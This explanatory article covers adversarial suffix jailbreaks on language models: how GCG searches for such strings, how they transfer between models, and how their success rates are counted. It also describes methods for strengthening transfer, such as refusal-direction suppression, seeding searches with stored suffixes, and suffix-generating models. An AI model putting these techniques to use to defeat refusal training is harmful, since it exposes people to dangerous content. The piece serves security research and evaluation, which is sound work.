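# Stored adversarial suffixes and the transfer of attack strings between language models

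## What is an adversarial suffix, and what does transfer mean?

An adversarial suffix is a string of text that an attacker adds to the end of a request so that a language model answers it instead of refusing. A computer search finds the string, which is usually meaningless to people. Some suffixes also work on requests and models that were not used in the search. Researchers call this transfer. It matters for security because someone can compute a suffix once, save it, and later send it to systems whose internals they have never seen. Security testers also save suffixes and replay them to check whether a newer model is still vulnerable to them.

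A language model learns to continue text by training on a very large amount of writing. Much of it is scraped from the internet and includes abuse, fraud and instructions for doing harm, so the model can produce the same kinds of text. Developers therefore train it further. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from example conversations, some of which show an assistant declining a request. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers, and training pushes the model toward the ones they prefer. Safety training is the part of this work that deals with harmful requests. It teaches the model to respond to them with a refusal, a reply in which it declines to help. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023), the paper that made suffix attacks well known, uses "alignment" to mean only this safety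 training.

Refusal training leaves a model able to produce harmful answers, and a jailbreak is an input that elicits one. People write most jailbreaks by hand, setting up a scenario, perhaps a role or a story, in which the forbidden reply seems natural. This takes ingenuity, and the results tend to be brittle. An optimised suffix is a short run of tokens (the words and word fragments that a model reads) added to the end of the user's unchanged request. Zou and colleagues used 20 tokens in their experiments. A search method called Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) picks tokens that make the reply likely to open with an affirmative phrase, after which the rest of the answer usually follows. Human testers are unlikely to hit on such gibberish, as Meade, Patel and Reddy point out in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (2024), but a computer can generate it in bulk. To study why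 suffixes transfer, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues generated 10,000 of them for each model they examined in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025).

### What the attacker can see

GCG needs gradients, the numbers that show how a small change in the input would shift the model's output, and computing them requires a copy of the model's weights. An attacker who has the weights and gradients has white-box access. One who can only send inputs and read outputs has black-box access, which is all that makers of closed commercial models normally give. NIST (2025), the American standards institute, defines white-box access more strictly, requiring knowledge of the training data as well, and classifies an attacker who has the weights but not the data as "gray-box". By that definition, much of the suffix research on open models that is described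 as white-box is gray-box.

Transfer lets an attacker use a suffix optimised on an open model against a closed one. Zou and colleagues optimised suffixes on Vicuna, an openly available chat model, then tested them on commercial systems with 388 harmful requests. GPT-3.5 complied with 1.8 per cent of the requests without a suffix and 34.3 per cent with the better of two Vicuna suffixes. Claude 2 complied with none in either case. All of these systems are now several generations old. Meade and colleagues tried suffixes from the same source models on a wider range of open models and found that transfer was inconsistent even at the time, with none measured on some models.

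Attackers can also target a closed model without transfer. NIST describes black-box attacks that search by trial and error, using the target's scores or just its final labels. Against classifiers, recent attacks of this kind typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. Quotas can limit these queries and a defender may notice them, while trying a saved string takes only one query.

### Two kinds of transfer, and the word "universal"

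A suffix optimised for request A on model M may also work for request B on model M, and it may work on model N. These are different findings, but readers can easily mistake one for the other. Ball and colleagues call the first intra-model transfer (a new request on the same model) and the second inter-model transfer (a new model, with either the old request or a new one). In their data, some suffixes fail on the request they were optimised for but succeed on others.

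Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) define transfer differently in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. They call an attack "direct" if the model used to build it is also the target, and "transfer" if the target is a different model. By this definition, a suffix reused for a new request on the same model is still a direct attack.

Papers use "universal" in two senses. Zou and colleagues call a suffix universal if it works whatever the request, and "transferable" if it works on other models. Universality in their sense is a matter of degree. A suffix that they optimised on 25 requests against Llama-2-7B-Chat, an open model from Meta, worked on 84 per cent of 100 new ones. Meade and colleagues use "universal" for transfer across models, and they call transfer consistent only if a suffix works on a majority of the other models. The two papers' titles, which include "Universal" and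 "Not Universal", therefore contradict each other less than they seem to. Meade and colleagues reproduced part of the earlier results and found that most suffixes optimised on models with fine-tuning alone did carry over to new kinds of harmful request. The older sense of "universal", one string for many requests, is the better one to keep, since "transfer" already covers the move between models.

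### Static, dynamic and adaptive attacks

A saved suffix is a static attack, meaning its wording is fixed before the test begins and does not change in response to the target. A fixed collection of such strings is a static attack set. In a dynamic attack, the attacker searches against the live target, using its replies, scores or gradients to choose the next attempt. An adaptive attack is designed or tuned against a particular defence.

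Dynamic and adaptive attacks overlap but are not the same. Suppose a model is protected by a filter for gibberish. Running GCG on the model while ignoring the filter is dynamic but not adaptive. Changing the search to also favour readable text makes it adaptive. Either search produces a string that can be saved and used as a static attack on another model. NIST insists on testing defences with adaptive attacks because researchers have repeatedly published defences that withstood weak attacks but later failed against stronger ones.

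### Counting successes

The usual measure is the attack success rate, or ASR: the share of attempts that a judge counts as successful. For a single suffix Ball and colleagues write it as the number of requests that the suffix jailbreaks divided by the number on which they tried it. Taken alone, this figure does not show that the suffix did anything, since the model may have answered some of the requests without it. Meade and colleagues therefore report ΔASR:

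ΔASR = (ASR with the suffix) − (ASR without the suffix), with negative values set to zero.

Suppose a model answers 8 of 100 harmful requests as they stand and 20 when the suffix is added. Its ASR is 20 per cent, but its ΔASR is 12 percentage points. If a second model answers none of the requests without the suffix and 12 with it, its ASR is 12 per cent, but its ΔASR is the same as the first model's.

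ΔASR is a net figure, though, because a suffix can also make the model fail on requests it used to answer. If all 8 requests that the first model answered unaided are among the 20, the suffix has made it answer 12 of the 92 it used to refuse, or 13 per cent. If 3 of the 8 now fail, the suffix has added 15 of the 92, or about 16 per cent, but ΔASR is the same. Ball and colleagues avoid this problem in their plots of transfer by leaving out requests that the model already answers without a suffix. If a study sets negative values to zero for each suffix and then takes the mean, it will report a small positive effect even where the values only vary at random.

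In tests by Zou and colleagues, GPT-4 complied with 8 per cent of bare requests. Adding a plain instruction to begin the reply with a phrase of agreement, which needs no search, raised compliance to 13.1 per cent, and adding the better Vicuna suffix raised it to 34.5 per cent. The optimised suffix therefore gained about 26 points over the bare request and about 21 over the plain instruction.

The definition of an attempt also varies. On PaLM-2, a Google model from 2023, the best single suffix in the same study succeeded on 36.1 per cent of requests. The rate was 66.0 per cent when the researchers counted a request as broken if any of four strings worked. In both cases, each string had eight sampled replies in which to succeed. More tries produce more successes, so a fair baseline gives the request without a suffix as many tries as the attack had.

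### Who decides that an attack worked

A person can judge the replies, but a test with thousands of them needs an automatic judge. The simplest is a program that searches each reply for stock phrases of apology and refusal, and counts the attack as a success if it finds none. This is fast and takes little compute, but it cannot tell a harmful answer from a confused one. Zou and colleagues noticed that a very long suffix made GPT-4 ask for clarification more often, and the program would count such a reply as a jailbreak if its list had no matching phrase. It would also count a reply that apologises and then complies as a refusal.

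A classifier reads the request and the reply and labels the pair harmful or harmless. Meade and colleagues used one called Llama-Guard because they found phrase matching too brittle. The remaining option is to give a general language model written criteria and ask it for a verdict. Ball and colleagues did this with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and compared a sample of its verdicts with human ones. The two agreed in 98.65 per cent of cases. That figure applies only to their requests and target models, so another test would need its own check.

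Chouldechova and colleagues treat any such judge as an imperfect stand-in for the standard the tester cares about, such as an expert's ruling on whether a reply breaks a stated policy. A standard can be precise without being sensible, and their deliberately silly example is a rule that calls a reply unsafe if it contains the word "hibiscus". They also note growing doubt about the common habit of equating refusal with safety. How much judges' errors distort scores on stored attacks is discussed later.

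### Transfer before chatbots

Researchers first observed transfer in image recognition. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) reported that tiny, calculated changes to a picture could make a neural network misclassify it, and that other networks often misclassified the same altered picture. One experiment split a set of 60,000 handwritten digits into halves. Networks A and B, which had layers of different sizes, were trained on one half, and network C, built like A, was trained on the other. The researchers then altered test images until A misclassified all of them.

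| Change to the test images | Error of B (same data as A) | Error of C (different data) |
|---|---|---|
| Small changes calculated against A | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| Random noise of about the same size | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| The changes against A, enlarged | 98% | 43% |
| Random noise of the enlarged size | 2.8% | 2.7% |

The noise rows serve as a baseline, as the bare request does in ΔASR. With the small changes, much of C's error would have occurred anyway, and transfer between the two halves of the data was weak, but it was unmistakable when the changes were enlarged. A year later, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) added that models which misclassify the same altered input often give it the same wrong label, which suggests that their errors have a common source.

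In *Transferability in Machine Learning*, Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016) used transfer to attack systems they could not inspect. They first measured transfer between different kinds of classifier and found it strong but very uneven. Decision trees misclassified between 47 and 89 per cent of the images made against other techniques, while deep neural networks misclassified between 1 and 38 per cent. They then sent 800 queries to a digit classifier hosted by Amazon, trained a simple local model to imitate its answers, and altered images to fool the imitation. Amazon's classifier misclassified 96.19 per cent of these images, compared with about 8 per cent of ordinary test images. The same method reached 88.94 per cent on a classifier hosted by Google. Suffix attacks on closed chatbots later used much the same method, except that the attacker usually starts from an existing open model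 instead of training an imitation.

Text was harder to attack than images, because a word cannot change by one per cent the way a pixel can. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, used gradients to choose whole tokens for short "triggers" meant to produce a chosen error on any input from a dataset. One trigger, found on the smallest version of the language model GPT-2, led to explicitly racist statements in 63 per cent of samples, and in 58 per cent on a version three times the size. For models that answer questions about a passage, transfer varied by trigger. A trigger for "why" questions succeeded more often on a model it was not optimised against (49.7 per cent) than on its source model (31.6 per cent), while a trigger for "who" questions fell from 48.3 per cent on the source to 4.2 per cent on the other model.

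GPT-2 had no refusal training, so these triggers did not have to overcome refusals. Wallace and colleagues also found that optimising against two source models at once improved transfer for most types of question. Four years later, Zou and colleagues also optimised against multiple models at once, this time using models trained to refuse.

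## How is a suffix optimised to work on many requests and several models?

GCG starts with an arbitrary string and changes it one token at a time, over hundreds of steps, to make the model more likely to begin its reply affirmatively. Zou and colleagues targeted this opening instead of the harmful answer because a request can have many suitable answers. Optimising for one exact answer would miss the others and tie the suffix to that request.

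The search needs a number to reduce, called the loss. Let x be the request, s the suffix and y the chosen opening, which consists of the tokens y₁ to y_H. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to this opening:

L(x, s) = −log p(y | x, s) = −Σₖ log p(yₖ | x, s, y₁ … yₖ₋₁)

The sum has one term for each token of the opening. The loss is 0 if the model is certain to produce the opening, 0.69 if the probability is one half, and 6.9 if it is one in a thousand.

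The opening also restates the request. Zou and colleagues considered aiming only for a first word of agreement, but a suffix could produce that word by telling the model to ignore the request and write a joke instead.

### Choosing the tokens

A token cannot change by a small amount as a pixel can, so GCG represents each token as a list of zeros with a single 1 at the token's position in the vocabulary, and treats these entries as if they could vary smoothly. The gradient then has one number for every token in the vocabulary, which estimates how the loss would change if that token replaced the current one. The estimate is reliable only for very small changes, and replacing a token is a large change, so a swap that looks good by its gradient may increase the loss.

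For this reason GCG uses gradients only to suggest candidates. At each position in the suffix, it shortlists the 256 tokens with the most promising gradients. It then picks 512 swaps at random from all the shortlists, runs the model on each new suffix to find its true loss, and keeps the swap with the lowest loss. The method is "greedy" because at each step it takes the best swap it tested without looking ahead.

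An earlier method, AutoPrompt, picks one position in advance and tests swaps only there. With the same number of tests per step, GCG made Vicuna reproduce a specified harmful string in 88 per cent of cases, compared with 25 per cent for AutoPrompt. The gap was much smaller when any compliant answer counted as a success. GCG then succeeded in 99 per cent of cases on Vicuna and 56 per cent on Llama 2, compared with 95 and 45 per cent for AutoPrompt.

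The gradients may matter less than the testing. Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard (2026), in *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors*, replaced the shortlist with random swaps and kept the rest of the procedure much the same. They compared the plain version of their search with GCG on Llama 2, using the same number of tests, the same suffix length and one attempt per request. Their search succeeded on 42 per cent of requests and GCG on 45 per cent, a difference within the margin of error. Their search still needs the probabilities that the model assigns to tokens, so it does not work on a system that returns only text.

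### Adding up requests and models

To make one suffix serve many requests and several source models, GCG adds up their losses:

L_total(s) = Σₘ Σⱼ Lₘ(xⱼ, s)

Here j runs over the requests and m over the models. A swap that helps with one request but hurts more on the others raises the total, so the search tends to keep swaps that help across requests and models. Zou and colleagues started with one request and added the next only when the suffix worked on all the earlier ones, which gave better results than using all the requests from the start.

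On Llama 2, a suffix optimised on many requests worked better than suffixes optimised for individual ones. The individual suffixes worked in 56 per cent of cases, while a single suffix optimised on 25 requests worked on 88 per cent of those and on nearly as many new ones. *AmpleGCG* (Liao and Sun, 2024) reports the same pattern, with individual suffixes succeeding on 1 of 100 test requests and one shared suffix on 39. However, 56 of the 100 were chosen because individual optimisation had already failed on them, which exaggerates the contrast. A likely reason shared suffixes do better is that a search over many requests cannot settle on a string that exploits the wording of just one.

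*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attack on Large Language Models* (2025) extends the sum to every request in a dataset, processing them in batches that fit in memory, and then scores the suffix on the same dataset. This score shows that one suffix can work on many requests, but not how well it would work on requests that the search did not use.

Losses from any set of models can be added, because each loss is a single number. The gradients used to make the shortlist can be added only if the models share a tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens and numbers them. A gradient has one entry per vocabulary token. Llama 2 has 32,000 tokens and Qwen, an open model from Alibaba, has 151,643, so their gradients differ in length, and the same position in each usually stands for a different piece of text. Zou and colleagues did not face this problem because they combined Vicuna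 with Guanaco, another open chat model built on Meta's LLaMA, which uses the same tokenizer. The restriction applies only to the search, because a finished suffix is ordinary text that any model's tokenizer can process.

It is less clear how much extra source models improve transfer. When Zou and colleagues added two Guanaco models to two Vicuna models, success rose from 2.6 to 37.6 per cent on Claude 1 and from 34.3 to 47.4 per cent on GPT-3.5, but fell from 34.5 to 29.1 per cent on GPT-4. The figures with the Guanaco models come from one suffix, and those without them come from the better of two. Repeated searches can give very different results. In *Guiding not Forcing*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran a GCG variant three times on the same source model and averaged 46.8 per cent success on GPT-3.5, with a standard deviation of 17.9 points. Ball and colleagues repeated the search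 from 100 random starts for each source request and found that some suffixes worked on many more requests than others. The changes on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could therefore be due to chance, though chance is a less likely explanation for the larger rise on Claude 1.

The random search of Nurlanov and colleagues can combine source models with different tokenizers, because each model splits the candidate text with its own tokenizer. The paper is from 2026, but the closed models it targets are from 2023 and 2024.

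| Source models | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 68.3% | 14.6% | 31.7% |
| Llama 2, Vicuna, Qwen | 82.9% | 12.2% | 51.2% |
| Llama 3, Vicuna, Qwen | 61.0% | 22.0% | 41.5% |

Mixing tokenizers sometimes improved transfer in Nurlanov and colleagues' experiments, but the results don't establish their claim that it is the key driver. Adding Vicuna and Qwen to Llama 2 improved transfer to two of the three target models. Replacing Llama 2 with Llama 3 then improved transfer to GPT-4 Turbo but reduced it to the other two, so no mix was best on all three. The percentages are consistent with a set of 41 requests, in which case the GPT-4 Turbo gain would be from five successful requests to nine. Each request also counted as a success if any of up to 20 strings worked.

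### What a search costs

Zou and colleagues used a suffix of 20 tokens, a shortlist of 256 per position, 512 tests per step and 500 steps. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the cost for one request on one model works out as follows:

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Possible single-token swaps per step | 20 × 32,000 | about 640,000 |
| Swaps on the shortlists | 20 × 256 | 5,120 |
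| Swaps tested per step | set in advance | 512 |
| Swaps tested in the whole search | 512 × 500 | 256,000 |

At each step, the search tests a tenth of the shortlisted swaps and less than a thousandth of the possible ones. For one request on one model, it still runs the model 256,000 times, besides computing a gradient at every step. For a suffix that must work on 25 requests and two models, each test takes up to 50 runs, so the whole search could take 12.8 million runs. The actual number is lower because the search adds requests one at a time.

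Liao and Sun timed the searches on a single A100, a data-centre graphics processor. They halved the tests per step and doubled the steps on Llama 2, which kept the total number of tests the same. Separate searches for 100 requests took 122 hours, or about 73 minutes each. A search for one suffix to cover many requests took 6 hours.

Trying a stored universal suffix takes one query per request on each model and no access to the weights, so a tester can try 100 requests on each of ten new models with 1,000 queries. Running GCG afresh for every request on every model would take 1,000 searches, or about 50 days on one such processor if all ten models were as small as Llama-2-7B. Saving this computing time is the economic reason for storing suffixes.

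Larger models widen the gap because each test takes more computation. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025), which ran GCG on open models of different sizes, also reports that the search succeeds less often on larger ones. It attributes the decline to the more complicated way a larger model's loss responds to changes in the input. Testers therefore have a strong incentive to optimise suffixes on small open models and reuse them on other models. How well a suffix transfers depends on how closely the search has fitted it to the small models.

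### When a lower loss stops helping

During one search on four Vicuna and Guanaco models, Zou and colleagues tracked the loss on those models and the suffix's success rate on closed models that the search never used. In the first half of the search, the loss fell steeply and transfer rose. In the second half, the loss levelled off and transfer declined. They interpreted this as a sign of overfitting, the tendency of an optimiser to exploit peculiarities of the examples it works on. On this account, early swaps find weaknesses that many models share, while later ones make small improvements that depend on the exact weights of the four source models and either have no effect on other models or reduce success on them.

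The decline could also occur because a lower loss does not always mean a more successful attack, even on the source model. Liao and Sun found that suffixes with a low loss often failed because the first token of the opening remained unlikely. Suppose one suffix gives the first of ten tokens a probability of 0.2 and each of the others 0.99, for a loss of 1.70. A second suffix gives the first token 0.6 and each of the others 0.8, for a loss of 2.52. GCG would choose the first suffix. Yet if the model samples tokens according to their probabilities, the first suffix produces the affirmative first token only one time in five, compared with three times in five for the second.

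Separating this problem from overfitting to the source models requires comparing success on the source models with success on other models, which a plot of loss and transfer cannot do. Nurlanov and colleagues made this comparison for suffixes of different lengths. Suffixes of 40 to 60 tokens worked best on Llama 2, the source model, while those of 5 to 20 tokens transferred better to GPT-3.5 and Gemini. This is what we would expect from overfitting, since a longer suffix gives the search more freedom to fit the source model.

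Overfitting can also affect the choice of search method. *Claudini* (2026) compares search methods at a fixed compute budget and reports that the methods with the lowest loss on a training request were not the most successful on 40 held-out requests.

Yang and colleagues trace part of the problem to the objective. A string transfers from model A to model B only if it jailbreaks both, and a search on A has no information about which strings jailbreak B. The objective also limits the search to jailbreaks of A that make its reply begin with one exact phrase. Models differ in wording and layout. Llama 3 and Gemma, for instance, put the label of a numbered step in bold, while Llama 2 leaves it plain. A loss that covers every token of a fixed opening rewards a suffix for controlling such details, which don't affect whether the answer is harmful.

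With a looser objective and Llama 3 as the source, average success on seven other models rose from 18.4 to 50.3 per cent, and success on Llama 3 itself rose from 31.5 to 85.2 per cent. The strict objective had made good strings harder to find on any model, including the source. Overfitting alone would not explain the increase on Llama 3. Average success still varied widely between targets after the change, at 88.2 per cent on Vicuna, 13.5 per cent on GPT-4 and 10.7 per cent on Gemma.

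A suffix can fail even on a model that shares its source model's architecture and nearly all its weights. *Snare* (2026) tested suffixes on open models and on versions of them with a small set of added weights. Transfer was close to zero in both directions. Because the added weights were trained as a defence against suffix searches, the result does not show that ordinary updates would have the same effect.

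### Using old suffixes to find new ones

A stored suffix can also serve as the starting point for a new search. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing Adversarial Suffix Transfer Learning on Aligned Large Language Models*, built a two-stage method, DeGCG, on this idea. The first stage searches for a suffix that produces an affirmative first word, whatever the request. The second stage starts from that suffix and optimises it on the target model for the full opening of the reply. They split the search because the first token is hard to optimise, as Liao and Sun had also noticed. After 100 steps of ordinary GCG on Llama 2, the loss on the first token was still above 10, a probability of less than 1 in 20,000. Searching for that token alone brought its loss close to zero in the same time.

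The table gives success rates on 159 held-out requests to Llama 2. Ordinary GCG started from an arbitrary string and reached 19.5 per cent after 500 steps. The two-stage searches also ran for 500 steps in total.

| Model that supplied the starting suffix | Start from a first-word search | Start from an ordinary GCG search |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 itself | 39.0% | not reported |
| Starling-LM | 29.6% | 12.6% |
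| Mistral-Instruct | 28.9% | 23.9% |
| OpenChat-3.5 | 25.2% | 23.3% |

Starting from another model's suffix worked better than starting from an arbitrary string in five of the six cases, even where the tokenizers differed. Starting suffixes optimised only for the first word were consistently more useful, perhaps because they were less specific to one set of requests. Borrowed suffixes helped little on less resistant targets. Ordinary GCG already reached 84.4 per cent on Mistral-Instruct, and searches that started from other models' suffixes reached between 78.6 and 86.8 per cent.

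The suffixes from the first stage rarely worked on their own, even on Llama 2, but they made the next stage more successful. A suffix that almost never works unchanged can therefore save effort for an attacker who can continue the search, which requires the target's gradients. Liu and colleagues tested only open models of about 7 billion parameters, and they say they have no theoretical explanation for why the starting points carry over.

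GCG normally keeps one suffix per search and discards the rest, many of which also work. When Liao and Sun kept every candidate for 30 requests to Llama 2, the share of requests with at least one working suffix rose from 20 to about 77 per cent, and those requests had an average of over 12,000 working suffixes each. They then trained a language model, AmpleGCG, on successful pairs of request and suffix, so that it could write suffixes for new requests without a search.

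AmpleGCG produced 200 suffixes per request in about 4 seconds, and for 99 of 100 test requests at least one of them worked on Llama 2. On average, only about 11 of the 200 worked, or between 5 and 6 per cent, so each attempt was far less reliable than GCG's single shared suffix, which succeeded on 39 per cent of the same requests. AmpleGCG's advantage is that it supplies many different attempts quickly. When trained on suffixes from Vicuna and Guanaco models and given 200 tries per request, it succeeded on 92 per cent of 50 requests on a GPT-3.5 model of the time, but only 6 per cent on GPT-4. The 4 seconds also exclude the time needed to produce the training data, which came from separate GCG searches on 445 requests. At 73 minutes each, those searches would have taken over 500 hours on Llama 2 alone.

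A generator can also learn from a target that returns only text. Bahrami Karkevandi, Vishwamitra and Najafirad (2024), in *Can Reinforcement Learning Unlock the Hidden Dangers in Aligned Large Language Models?*, trained a very small language model on GCG suffixes found on Vicuna. They then fine-tuned it with reinforcement learning, rewarding suffixes that led Mistral to reply in an affirmative tone. The resulting suffixes succeeded on 91 per cent of 400 held-out requests to Mistral, compared with 87 per cent for a single Vicuna suffix sent unchanged.

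This is a small gain, and the study gives no success rate for the requests without a suffix, so it is unclear how much either suffix contributed. The study measured success with a list of refusal phrases, and *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* found that this type of check substantially overstates GCG's success. The adjustment also took 10,000 training steps that relied on live replies from Mistral, so an attacker who adapts stored suffixes this way loses most of the reduction in queries that made them attractive.

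## How often do suffixes work on models they were not optimised against?

Published success rates for suffixes sent unchanged to a new model range from zero to nearly 100 per cent. The highest are for open models from 2023. In a test from June 2026, strings optimised on a small open model worked less than 2 per cent of the time on three of four commercial models. The rates vary partly because the models differ and partly because of how researchers counted successes, which strings they kept and which requests they used.

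### Commercial models in 2023

Zou and colleagues ran three searches, each on 25 requests. Two used Vicuna models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, and the third added two Guanaco models. Each search produced one suffix, and the researchers joined the three end to end to make a fourth string. They tried these strings on five commercial models with 388 new requests. The table gives the percentage of requests that succeeded.

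| Added to the request | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.8 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Better of the two Vicuna suffixes | 34.3 | 34.5 | 2.6 | 0.0 | 31.7 |
| Vicuna and Guanaco suffix | 47.4 | 29.1 | 37.6 | 1.8 | 36.1 |
| All three suffixes joined together | 79.6 | 24.2 | 38.4 | 1.3 | 14.4 |
| Any of the four strings | 86.6 | 46.9 | 47.9 | 2.1 | 66.0 |

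For the last row, the researchers tried the strings one after another and stopped at the first success. The result estimates what share of requests someone with four saved strings could get answered. It is a poor guide to how reliable one string is, since on GPT-3.5 it is nearly twice the rate of the best short suffix.

The four strings also tended to succeed on the same requests. At least one string worked on 46.9 per cent of requests to GPT-4, but the figure would have been 65 per cent or more if their successes had been independent. Some requests worked with several strings and others with none, so the success rate depends on which requests a tester picks. It also depends on wording. One of the researchers spent up to 30 seconds rephrasing each request that had failed on GPT-3.5, and got nearly all of them to work.

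No string worked best on every model. The joined string did far better than the short ones on GPT-3.5 but worse on GPT-4 and PaLM-2. An attacker with one try per request would not have known which one to send.

The PaLM-2 figures are not comparable with the others, because each string could succeed in any of eight sampled replies from PaLM-2 but had only one reply from each of the GPT and Claude models. A success rate of 36.1 per cent over eight replies could mean a rate per reply as low as 5.4 per cent, if all the requests were equally hard. The rate per reply would be 36.1 per cent only if the eight replies to each request always agreed. In the last row of the table, the attack had up to 32 chances to succeed against PaLM-2 on each request.

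The 2.1 per cent success rate on Claude 2 is 8 requests out of 388. No requests succeeded without a suffix, so the strings may have had a small effect, but a few misjudged replies could also explain the difference. Zou and colleagues also noticed that Claude's chat interface appeared to block some requests before they reached the model, unlike its programming interface. A low rate on a commercial product can therefore come from a filter around the model.

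The paper also gives figures that are not in its table. The text gives 87.9 per cent for GPT-3.5 and 53.6 per cent for GPT-4, and credits both to suffixes from the two Vicuna models alone. The introduction gives "up to 84%" for the two GPT models. The table is the better source because each row states which strings the researchers used and how they counted successes.

The same strings reached success rates of nearly 100 per cent on several open models that the searches had not used. On one of these, Pythia-12B, simply telling the model to begin with a phrase of agreement worked just as well, so the suffix added nothing. It is also unclear what the open-model figures measure, because the text describes them as the maximum over three suffixes and the chart's caption describes them as an average.

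### Thirteen open models in 2024

Meade and colleagues tested whether these results held more widely. They used three sets of source models from the earlier study: Vicuna-7B alone, the two Vicuna models, and the two Vicuna and two Guanaco models. For each set they ran GCG three times and averaged the results over the three suffixes. They tried the suffixes on 13 open models, using the same 25 requests they had optimised on. Reusing the requests should have favoured the attack, since only the model was new.

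Six of the 13 models had preference training for safety: two sizes of Gemma, two sizes of Llama 2 and two versions of Starling. Their developers used RLHF or direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses the same kind of comparisons but needs no separate model to score answers. The suffixes transferred poorly to all three families. The mean ΔASR was zero on Gemma-7B, Llama-2-7B and one of the Starling models.

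Those three models gave no harmful answers to the bare requests either, so a mean of zero implies that every attempt failed. Three suffixes and 25 requests make 75 attempts for each set of source models. If the attempts were independent, 75 failures would rule out a true success rate above about 4 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. They are not fully independent, because the three suffixes were tested on the same requests, so the true rate could be somewhat higher.

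The suffixes transferred unevenly to the other models. Suffixes from two of the three sets had some effect on MPT-7B, and those from the Vicuna-only sets worked on Guanaco-7B. OpenChat-3.5 resisted them although it had no preference training for safety.

Meade and colleagues then optimised suffixes on the preference-trained models, to see whether models that were harder to attack would yield stronger suffixes. They optimised three suffixes on each of the six models alone and three on each family's two models together. None of these nine sets produced suffixes that transferred consistently. Suffixes from Llama-2-7B failed on Llama-2-13B, and vice versa, although the two models differ mainly in size.

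However, the second of these failures is weak evidence about transfer, because the suffixes optimised against Llama-2-13B barely worked on that model, with a mean ΔASR of 4 per cent. Two of the three had no effect, so the third must have worked on about 3 of the 25 requests.

Models that had learned to refuse through fine-tuning alone were easier targets. Meade and colleagues compared 63 suffixes from 21 sets of source models and reported the best set for each target. Suffixes transferred often to Koala-7B, which its developers had trained to imitate the replies of larger models, and to Saferpaca-7B, a Llama 2 model fine-tuned on ordinary instructions and 2,000 safety examples. They had almost no effect on Llama-2-7B-Chat or the Starling model. Without a suffix, Saferpaca-7B gave harmful answers to only about 2 per cent of requests on average across five benchmarks.

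These findings do not show that the 2023 numbers were wrong. When Meade and colleagues reused the original 388 requests and the first study's method of judging replies by searching for refusal phrases, they got similar or higher success rates on four open models. They also reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little transfer to GPT-4. They gave less weight to the results on commercial models because providers may have patched the models against known strings, and outsiders cannot see the models' filters or hidden instructions.

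Their replication also shows how much the result from a single good suffix can overstate the method's typical success rate. The 2023 study reported that one suffix optimised on Llama-2-7B worked on 84 per cent of new requests to the same model. In the replication, the best of three suffixes worked on 59.7 per cent, and the average was 38.0 per cent with a standard deviation of 19.8 points.

### Suffixes made from a single request

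The 2024 workshop paper *Stronger Universal and Transfer Attacks by Suppressing Refusals* argued that transfer is easier to get than either study suggests. It reported that suffixes optimised on one model and one request can work on many requests and on other models. Among 50 suffixes optimised on Llama 2, the best for each target worked on 86 per cent of requests to Mistral, 56 per cent to Vicuna and 50 per cent to GPT-3.5.

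In *Stronger Universal and Transferable Attacks by Suppressing Refusals*, the full version of the work, Huang, Shah and colleagues (2025) optimised a suffix on a single open model for each of 50 harmful requests. They then tried every suffix on all 50 requests and on five open models, using the classifier Llama Guard 2 as the judge. The table compares two ways of scoring the same GCG suffixes. The first tests each suffix only on the request it was made for, and the second tests the best of the 50 suffixes on all 50 requests.

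| Target model | Each suffix on its own request | Best of 50 suffixes on all requests |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (also the source) | 34% | 88% |
| Llama 3 (also the source) | 2% | 18% |
| Vicuna 1.5 (transfer) | 50% | 94% |
| Mistral 0.1 (transfer) | 54% | 92% |
| Mistral 0.2 (transfer) | 22% | 82% |

Transfer to Llama 2 and Llama 3 also improved but stayed fairly low. On the source models, a randomly picked suffix did better across all 50 requests than the suffixes did on the requests they were made for. Huang and colleagues give several possible reasons, including that GCG stops far from the best available string, so much of a suffix's strength depends on luck in the search.

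The claim that transfer comes naturally needs two qualifications. Huang and colleagues estimate that fewer than 10 per cent of suffixes are strong in this way. They also chose the best suffix separately for each pair of source and target, which requires 2,500 replies from the target, one for each combination of 50 suffixes and 50 requests. An attacker who cannot run that many queries would have to guess which suffix to use. Choosing a suffix and scoring it on the same requests also makes it look somewhat more effective than it is.

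Plain GCG suffixes from Llama 3 did much worse on 50 held-out requests. They succeeded on 20 per cent of requests to GPT-3.5, 2 per cent (one request) each for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, and none for GPT-4.

Huang and colleagues then added a penalty to the search objective for activity along the model's refusal direction, which is the difference between its average internal activations on harmful and on harmless requests. They combined this method, IRIS, with GCG and with AutoDAN, which searches with a genetic algorithm. The table gives success rates on the held-out requests, again with Llama 3 as the source model.

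| Search method | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 20% | 0% | 2% | 2% |
| GCG with IRIS | 86% | 30% | 22% | 22% |
| AutoDAN | 72% | 14% | 60% | 56% |
| AutoDAN with IRIS | 90% | 52% | 86% | 76% |

The new objective clearly helped GCG, but the highest rates came from AutoDAN. Even without the new objective, AutoDAN reached 56 per cent on GPT-4o, compared with 2 per cent for plain GCG. The paper's headline figure of 76 per cent on GPT-4o is therefore not evidence about GCG suffixes. The same applies to any transfer figure that pools different kinds of attack string.

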